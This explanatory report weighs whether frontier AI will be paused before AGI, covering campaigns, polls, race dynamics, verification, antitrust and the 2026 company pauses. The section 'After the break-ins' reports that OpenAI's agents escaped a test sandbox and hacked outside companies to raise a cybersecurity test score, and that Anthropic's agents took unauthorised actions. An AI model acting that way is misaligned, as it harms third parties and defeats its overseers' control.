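# Will Frontier AI Development Be Paused Before AGI?

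## What would count as a pause, and who wants one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Since March 2023, campaigners, scientists and, more recently, employees of the leading AI companies have asked developers or governments to stop or slow that work, mostly because they fear systems that nobody can control. Their requests range from a six-month break to a permanent ban. Journalists, politicians and the campaigners themselves tend to call all of these a "pause", but the odds of getting one depend heavily on which request a forecaster means.

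### Kinds of pause

In a frontier-wide pause, all leading developers stop building AI above a stated level, for a fixed or open-ended period. "A pause" without a qualifier means a frontier-wide pause. A company pause is much more limited, because only one developer stops some or all of its own training. Two companies did this in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI halted some training for two weeks and Anthropic halted some for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A narrow pause stops one line of research while the rest continues. The obvious candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which are then used to build better ones still.

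Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause but published a pacing plan in September 2026. According to *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026), the plan starts with Anthropic letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Leading companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to how fast capabilities advance, for which they would need antitrust waivers. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want slower progress than this. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that reaching superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

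Developers can also promise in advance to stop if their models reach a stated level of danger before stated safeguards are in place. This is a conditional pause, and *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of it. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom stop if any one model fails. In the last, the law requires both the tests and the stop. The third version would amount to a conditional pause across the frontier if every leading developer signed up. In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco asked for a similar commitment. They wanted the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). This condition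 depends on what rivals do, so a company would not have to act until the others did.

A six-month pause ends automatically, whereas a prohibition lasts until someone lifts it and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. David Manheim's idea from the 2023 debate, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls a regulatory pause, falls between the two. It would stop development of new frontier models only until governments had set up an agency, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that could examine them.

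The phrase "before AGI" is also imprecise. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ. Stop AI, a protest group, reserves the term for a system more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind two of the best-known open letters, defines *superintelligence* as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In one respect that is an easier test than Stop AI's test for AGI, because it requires only "most" tasks. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employees' statement, that the labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

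If all leading developers stopped frontier development in 2028, two people could agree on every fact and still resolve the forecast differently. Someone with a loose definition of AGI might say it had already arrived, while someone waiting for a machine that can do every job would say it had not. A looser definition also leaves less time for a pause to come first.

### From six months to a permanent ban

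The public campaign began within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking to end AI research in general or the use of products already on the market.

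The letter has 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Steve Wozniak's. No lab paused and no government intervened. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought the request far too small. He argued in TIME that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies. Making such a system safe could take thirty years, he wrote, and nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. If he is right, six months would achieve almost nothing. He asked instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down large computer clusters, track every advanced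 chip sold and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as methods improved. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation, though he later stressed that he had not proposed nuclear first use. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt any of these measures.

MIRI has since moved towards his position as an institution. It spent most of its first two decades on technical research, then turned to raising the alarm (MIRI, 2025), chiefly through the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. MIRI now asks for "an urgent, international pause on frontier AI development". Its researchers have drafted a treaty, though *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026)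 concedes that the political will for one does not yet exist. The campaign around the book plans to march on Washington, but only if 100,000 people pledge to come. By May 2026, the page for the *March to Stop Superintelligence* showed 1,056 pledges.

PauseAI, a volunteer movement that started in 2023, has the most detailed treaty proposal among the protest groups. Under PauseAI (2024), all members of the United Nations would sign the treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs and new deployments. Developers could train a general model beyond GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. The threshold was 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or capabilities that the developer expects to exceed GPT-4's. The pause would last until people know how to build such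 systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and PauseAI acknowledges that this may never happen. PauseAI (2025), published four months later, drops the threshold and refers only to "the most powerful general AI systems". Developers had by then passed the old threshold, so a pause at GPT-4's level would have meant returning to less capable models.

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a pause is achievable, and its main technical reason is the chip supply chain. One company (ASML) makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, one (TSMC) manufactures those chips, and one (Nvidia) designs the leading AI processors, so governments would have few companies to monitor. As political precedents, PauseAI cites international agreements to ban ozone-depleting chemicals, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and the bans on human cloning that dozens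 of countries have adopted without any binding treaty. It adds that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California, would halt cutting-edge work for a while because China is far behind.

The supply-chain argument is the strongest, because states can physically monitor a supply chain. The case for starting with the United States alone weakens as Chinese developers close the gap. PauseAI also assumed that it would face few companies able to lobby against a pause. Its organisers no longer think so. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe an industry that can put dense, well-funded pressure on politicians.

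Da Rui and Fournes say a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and a movement able to exploit a triggering event when one comes. They acknowledge that much of this is missing. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They have had less than $600,000 over three years to build that support. A London protest that they call the largest on AI safety to date drew 300 people. They also argue that the belief that a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling. They have a point, because a politician who expects no one else to act has little reason to go first, but this doesn't show that the belief is false.

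ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators more than the public, proposes a three-phase plan in *A Narrow Path*. In the first phase, countries pass laws and build institutions that prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, they set up international oversight strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The group has since drafted bills for Britain and the United States, according to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records that Canadian members of parliament and senators from several parties have signed a statement for an international "trust but verify" regime against superintelligence. The statement is not a law, but it is more than most of the other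 groups have obtained.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban and the destruction of every existing model at or above GPT-4's level. It would first cap training at 10^25 operations, then lower the cap to 10^12 for all neural networks. An ordinary laptop can perform that many operations in seconds, so the ban would reach far beyond frontier AI. The group uses civil disobedience, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach with that of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Its members hope to engage 3.5% of the population in peaceful protest, or about twelve million people in the United States. They take that percentage from research on campaigns against tyrannical governments. On 22 February 2025, a handful of protesters chained the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat in front of it. A jury later convicted one of them, a 68-year-old woman, of trespassing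 and interfering with a business, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

### The broader coalitions of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify a length of time, a compute threshold or an agency. That brevity probably helps explain its broad support. The signatories include the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,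 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter.

Signatories disagree about what the Statement calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. More important for the forecast, the Statement covers only superintelligence. No government has enacted it, and one that did so word for word could still let companies continue up to AGI, so the prohibition would not amount to a pause before AGI.

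In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories say that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei signed it, as did Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

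This is a request for the tools to slow or stop AI development, and signing it does not amount to asking anyone to use them. Some signatories go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supports the tools but warns that a bad implementation could make things worse. Anthropic had already written in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quotes that sentence to MIRI's supporters as a reason to press politicians for an international halt.

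Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' statement within hours. Some in the industry credited the statement with the companies' pauses that summer, but the more direct cause was a series of incidents in which the companies' own AI agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The US government has not yet supplied the tools for such pacing.

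### Where Hinton and Bengio stand

The scientists campaigners cite most often are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI. Bengio signed the 2023 letter (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*), but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. Both signed the 2025 Statement. On 13 October 2026, both joined about 400 scientists in a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record when containment fails. As Constantin (2026) describes it in *'We're creating alien beings'*, the letter does not call for a pause.

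Hinton would like nobody to build uncontrollable superintelligence, but he expects AI development to go on. In September 2026 he told Australian radio that Amodei's call to slow down was sensible and that it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them, Wood reports. In October he said that AI development will not really stop, because its uses and the money behind it are too great, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wants regulators to approve frontier models before release, as they do new drugs, and thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. He puts the risk of human extinction from AI over the next few decades at 10% to 20%, though he admits that such figures rest on instinct.

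Bengio has become the more confrontational of the two. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and urges those who care most about safety to quit. This advice is in tension with *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories are trying to use their positions inside the same companies.

### What the public and researchers want

Polls find majorities for restraint, but their size depends on the question and on who is counted as opposed to the current course. The Future of Life Institute released one of the larger recent surveys, of 2,000 American adults, with its 2025 Statement. In Hardin's summary, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president,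 used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes everyone who did not endorse the status quo, including the undecided and people content with regulated progress. The 64% figure is the closest to a measure of support for a pause, but it concerns superintelligence, not the next frontier model.

Older polls by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, show a similar spread. Stop AI quotes 2023 results in which 72% wanted AI development to slow down and 63% agreed that regulators should "actively prevent AI superintelligence". 67% said yes when asked whether to restrict how powerful models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China. This is some evidence that support holds up against the most common objection, at least while the risk of falling behind is hypothetical.

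Far fewer people act on their support for a pause than express it in polls. Over 134,000 have signed the 2025 Statement online, about a thousand had pledged to march in Washington, and 300 turned up in London. These smaller numbers may matter more to elected politicians than the polls do, since Bricmont's difficulty was that too few voters were pressing her on the subject.

Researchers are more divided than the public. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Fewer than one in twenty chose "much slower", the option nearest to a pause. The survey predates the incidents and the employees' statement of 2026, and opinion may well have shifted since.

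## What stands in the way of a pause?

Some people would oppose a pause even if it were easy to arrange. Within weeks of the 2023 letter, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in an online discussion that a six-month pause was a bad idea. They wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. LeCun also thought human-level AI was so distant that nobody could yet say how to make it safe, just as nobody could have made jet engines safe before inventing them. That has become harder to argue since AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected, in a statement published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.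 Their dispute with the letter is about priorities, and a government could act on both sets of concerns. Accelerationists object to the delay itself. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), counts deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean fewer expected deaths than a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of killing all eight billion people. It is harder to say whether a year's delay would lower the risk by even that much.

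Dario Amodei thinks researchers could make better use of a pause now than in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently or deceive people to any real extent, so studying them for alignment problems was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. Participants in the Effective Altruism Forum's September 2023 debate on pausing had disagreed about whether a pause would help this research. Nora Belrose argued that it would backfire by cutting researchers off from the models they needed to study and by letting chips accumulate, which would allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended.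 Others wanted to delay the pause until models were advanced enough to learn from but not yet dangerous, which Astral Codex Ten called a "surgical" pause. Campaigners such as Holly Elmore wanted to stop as soon as possible. Amodei now uses the argument for a surgical pause to support slowing development, though not stopping it.

### The race as a game

Suppose two rival companies or countries, A and B, must each choose whether to stop or continue. The table gives A's score first and B's second, on an invented scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

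| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint stop to a race, but each would most like to continue while the other stops. Stopping alone is the worst outcome, because the one that stops loses its position and the dangerous AI arrives anyway. Whatever the other does, each scores one point more by continuing. So both continue and score 1 each, although they would each score 3 if both stopped.

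Inspection can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability p, early enough for the other side to start again, so that a cheater who is caught scores 1 instead of 4. Cheating then scores 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, on average. Keeping the agreement scores 3, so cheating is the worse choice once p is above one third. A larger prize raises this threshold, so if sole possession of advanced AI were worth 20 points, inspectors would need to catch nearly nine violations in ten.

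Fear of the technology works in the same direction. If each side thinks there is a 30% chance that its own AI will escape control, an outcome that scores 0, then continuing alone is worth only 2.8. Each side then prefers to stop if the other does. But if A expects B to continue, A still does better by continuing, so two rivals who would both rather stop can keep racing. John Strand, the owner of a security company, told TechRadar for its feature *Pacing the Frontier* that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will slow down too.

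In August 2025, Amodei said on a podcast that stopping was "just not possible", because geopolitical adversaries would carry on and investors had trillions of dollars at stake. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even a substantial slowdown was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could see no way to enforce an agreement with them. He proposed denying them chips for a few years instead, which would give the democracies a lead they could use to build more carefully.

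By June 2026 Anthropic had come to want the option of a pause, but it warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), overstates what the company asked for. In November, Amodei again called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

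A week later he qualified this, saying that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as putting the chances of this at "very low", particularly of keeping such a pause in place for long, "but we should try". If China joined, only the first of his November reasons would no longer apply. Since he would then accept a pause, that reason must be his main one, and his disagreement with the campaigners is mainly about whether China can be brought in.

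The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, would reverse his order. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to secure an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

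The two sides differ most over how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland and his colleagues think that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so they see no way to achieve it without a deal. If they are right about how long it takes, Amodei's plan would not allow enough time to make AI safe. But under their own plan, the United States would give up some of its lead before knowing whether China would respond. Being ready to resume development would limit that loss but not eliminate it.

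### Washington and Beijing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring such a military advantage that a country a few months behind might never catch up. A government that understood AI well enough to fear it would therefore also understand what it stood to lose by stopping. Both sides would be tempted to break any treaty, and with so much to gain from cheating, inspections would have to be nearly perfect. He wanted a long American lead, partly so that the United States would have time to slow down for safety. An Anthropic policy paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028 similarly argues that democracies must lead and that they already have a substantial advantage in computing power.

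The best reply is that a country gains nothing by winning the race if it then loses control of its AI, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to check that it can keep control. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on the leading country choosing to use its lead to work on safety, but President Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down.

Amodei's September essay quickly won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had already dissented (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). Two days after the essay, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He then posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). After meeting Chinese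 President Xi Jinping later that month, he compared fears about AI to the "hoax" of global warming and said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

He has been less consistent in practice. In June he signed an order giving the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release, and said he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing, according to The Straits Times. So he accepts some inspection of AI but objects to slowing it. Congress is no more likely to impose a pause in the near term. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks it is unlikely to pass significant safety legislation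 before a major incident.

Beijing rejected the September proposal for different reasons. Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Chinese commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation but proposes to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

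Xiang has found a real difficulty with the chip controls. Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only if the controls are in place, but Chinese officials see them as a reason to treat the whole proposal as an attack. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep them in place even while negotiating, which rules out the most obvious concession the United States could make.

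This criticism doesn't mean that Chinese leaders think AI is safe. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it weakens the claim that China would race regardless of the danger.

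The US and Chinese presidents have agreed on very little so far. At their September summit in Washington, they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though they discussed AI only briefly, according to Advance.hr's *Trump odbacuje kočnicu za AI, a Kini nudi samo kanal za incidente* (2026). After they discussed it again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that both sides wanted "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found this in no written statement. The presidents announced no limit on training and no inspections. The incident channel would still be useful to a later agreement, because each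 government could use it to ask the other about a suspicious event.

### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic concluded in a June report that a pause would be harder to police than nuclear arms control, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to solve this by controlling the chips, which training needs in great numbers.

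A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of PauseAI's old threshold, and monitor runs above 10^22. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to register it and move it to a monitored site. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and compare the number made with the number they could find. They would also check how data centres used the chips by monitoring power draw and network traffic, installing tamper-proof cameras, and rerunning samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

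The two limits complement each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a single cluster too small to register poses little danger. A thousand hidden H100s could reach that total in a month, using about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Inspectors might well miss a site of that size, but with current methods the resulting model would fall far short of the frontier. A run a hundred times larger would need about 100,000 H100s and roughly 140 megawatts of power to finish in a month. A government could hardly hide a site that large from satellites or from anyone counting chips.

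So inspectors only have to find violations large enough to matter. This margin gradually disappears as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is at the low end of estimates, then after three years the 100,000 chips become fewer than 4,000, which would fit in a warehouse. A violator could also split the work between several small sites, though training would be slower, or use chips smuggled before the count began.

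Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training more efficient, along with other work that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is the weakest part of their proposed treaty, because a few people with a modest number of chips can begin developing a better training method without a facility large enough to spot by satellite. The treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect such work. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but concede that better AI or new methods could undermine it. That risk is a reason to act early, and it makes a pause of several decades look much less secure than one of a few years.

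Inspection inside companies is easier. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. A White House accord recommends similar steps. These evaluators could notice if a company broke its promise to stop, but they couldn't detect a secret government project or work at a company that had never let them in. They could therefore verify an agreement between known American developers long before anyone could verify one with China.

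### Is it legal for rivals to stop together?

Even that smaller agreement may be unlawful. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts usually condemn deals between competitors to limit output, whatever their motives. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. AI companies could reply that they were setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but a joint decision to delay new models looks much like a limit on output. Private plaintiffs who win such cases collect three times their losses.

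There is reason for legal suspicion when companies agree to slow down, because they may also be agreeing to keep their places in the race, and a regulator can't easily tell from outside which was their aim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it.

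*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a narrow agreement among developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume when they meet a safety threshold. The agreement does not require a general halt or set a fixed number of models.

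Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle to their pausing scheme that developers would have to overcome. The legal risk depends on which of the scheme's four versions developers use. If each developer pauses voluntarily, there is no agreement to prosecute, though regular messages between rivals could start to look like one. A direct agreement between developers carries the most risk. If they use a shared auditor, each company signs a contract only with the auditor, but courts have punished competitors for coordinating through a common partner. A law requiring the pause is the safest version, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Apart from the statute, the versions that are easiest to defend in court are also the easiest for a company to abandon.

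Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The executive branch already has section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate on medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the administration would first have to find a threat to national defence, and Trump has so far said that the threat comes from slowing down.

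## What has been slowed so far, and could a crisis do more?

Trump opposes a slowdown and Congress has not acted, so many people on both sides expect a pause only after a crisis. Developers stopped some of their work in 2026, which partly tests that expectation. These were the main cases up to early December.

| When | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US export controls | Access to two released Claude models | 19 days | Halt to access, with no pause in development |
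| July–August | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability | Some OpenAI training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Company pause |
| July–August | Unauthorised actions by Anthropic's agents | Some Anthropic training and testing | Several weeks, longer for the riskiest parts | Company pause |
| From October | The labs' own reports of fast progress on code-breaking | AI cryptography research at three companies | Still in force in early December | Narrow pause |
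| From November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Company pause |

### After the break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the security breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training and called it the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

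OpenAI's written account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a more limited pause and adds a second trigger. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber danger on the company's own scale. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller-scale training continued.

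OpenAI resumed after better isolating its research computers and extending its monitoring. The monitoring may slow the company more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, so chips that once handled 100 such jobs now handle about 83. Over twelve weeks, that loses as much monitored work as a two-week stop would.

Anthropic responded similarly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In April, it had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By September, most of the training had resumed, although some high-risk training tasks still awaited manual review or better monitoring.

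Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accuses both companies of paying "lip service" to global guardrails while continuing development. This is a little harsh, since both accepted real delays, but each paused only the work that had gone wrong, until it had a fix.

Gizmodo records calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch", but the measures that followed were voluntary reviews and inspections. The White House called in the leading companies in early August, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resulting framework, which lets the government review frontier models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September and sets controls and audits. It is also voluntary and doesn't require anyone to stop training, so it is closer to ordinary safety regulation than to a pause.

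California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Slowdowns that no accident caused

The slowdown that came closest to a joint pause began privately over the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not determine whether all the companies had complied.

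Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused the work, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports. Anthropic had held off since October, one source said, and Google's cryptography research came to a virtual standstill in November. The NSA is considering permanent rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

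So three rivals stopped the same line of research at a government's request, before any disaster. This counts against the view that a pause, at least a narrow one, requires a crisis. But conditions were unusually favourable to a pause. The danger was specific, the NSA had the expertise to judge it, and the state already had a strong interest in protecting codes. Altman called encryption a special case for that reason. Few of these conditions hold for general AI research, where officials would have to stop commercially valuable work because of a danger that experts still dispute.

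One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The comparison overstates the loss, because Anthropic stopped its cryptography research but kept developing general models. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made the better objection that foreign companies would do the research themselves. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right over the long run, but even a short delay gives companies time to replace weak encryption. Google and Mozilla sped up their own replacements after the NSA's public warning in December.

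The American government has also held back finished models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and suspended access three days later to comply with export controls. It restored access on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly out of public view. The government can therefore act quickly against a particular model or field, even while the president says the country will not slow down, but there are no reports that it has ordered a company to stop training a general model.

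Anthropic's latest delay had no outside trigger, if Amodei's account is right. He announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones.

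The summer's incidents may still have influenced the delay, because they had already led Anthropic to pause some training while it improved its monitoring and secured its test environments. It is hard to say whether the company would have acted without the incidents.

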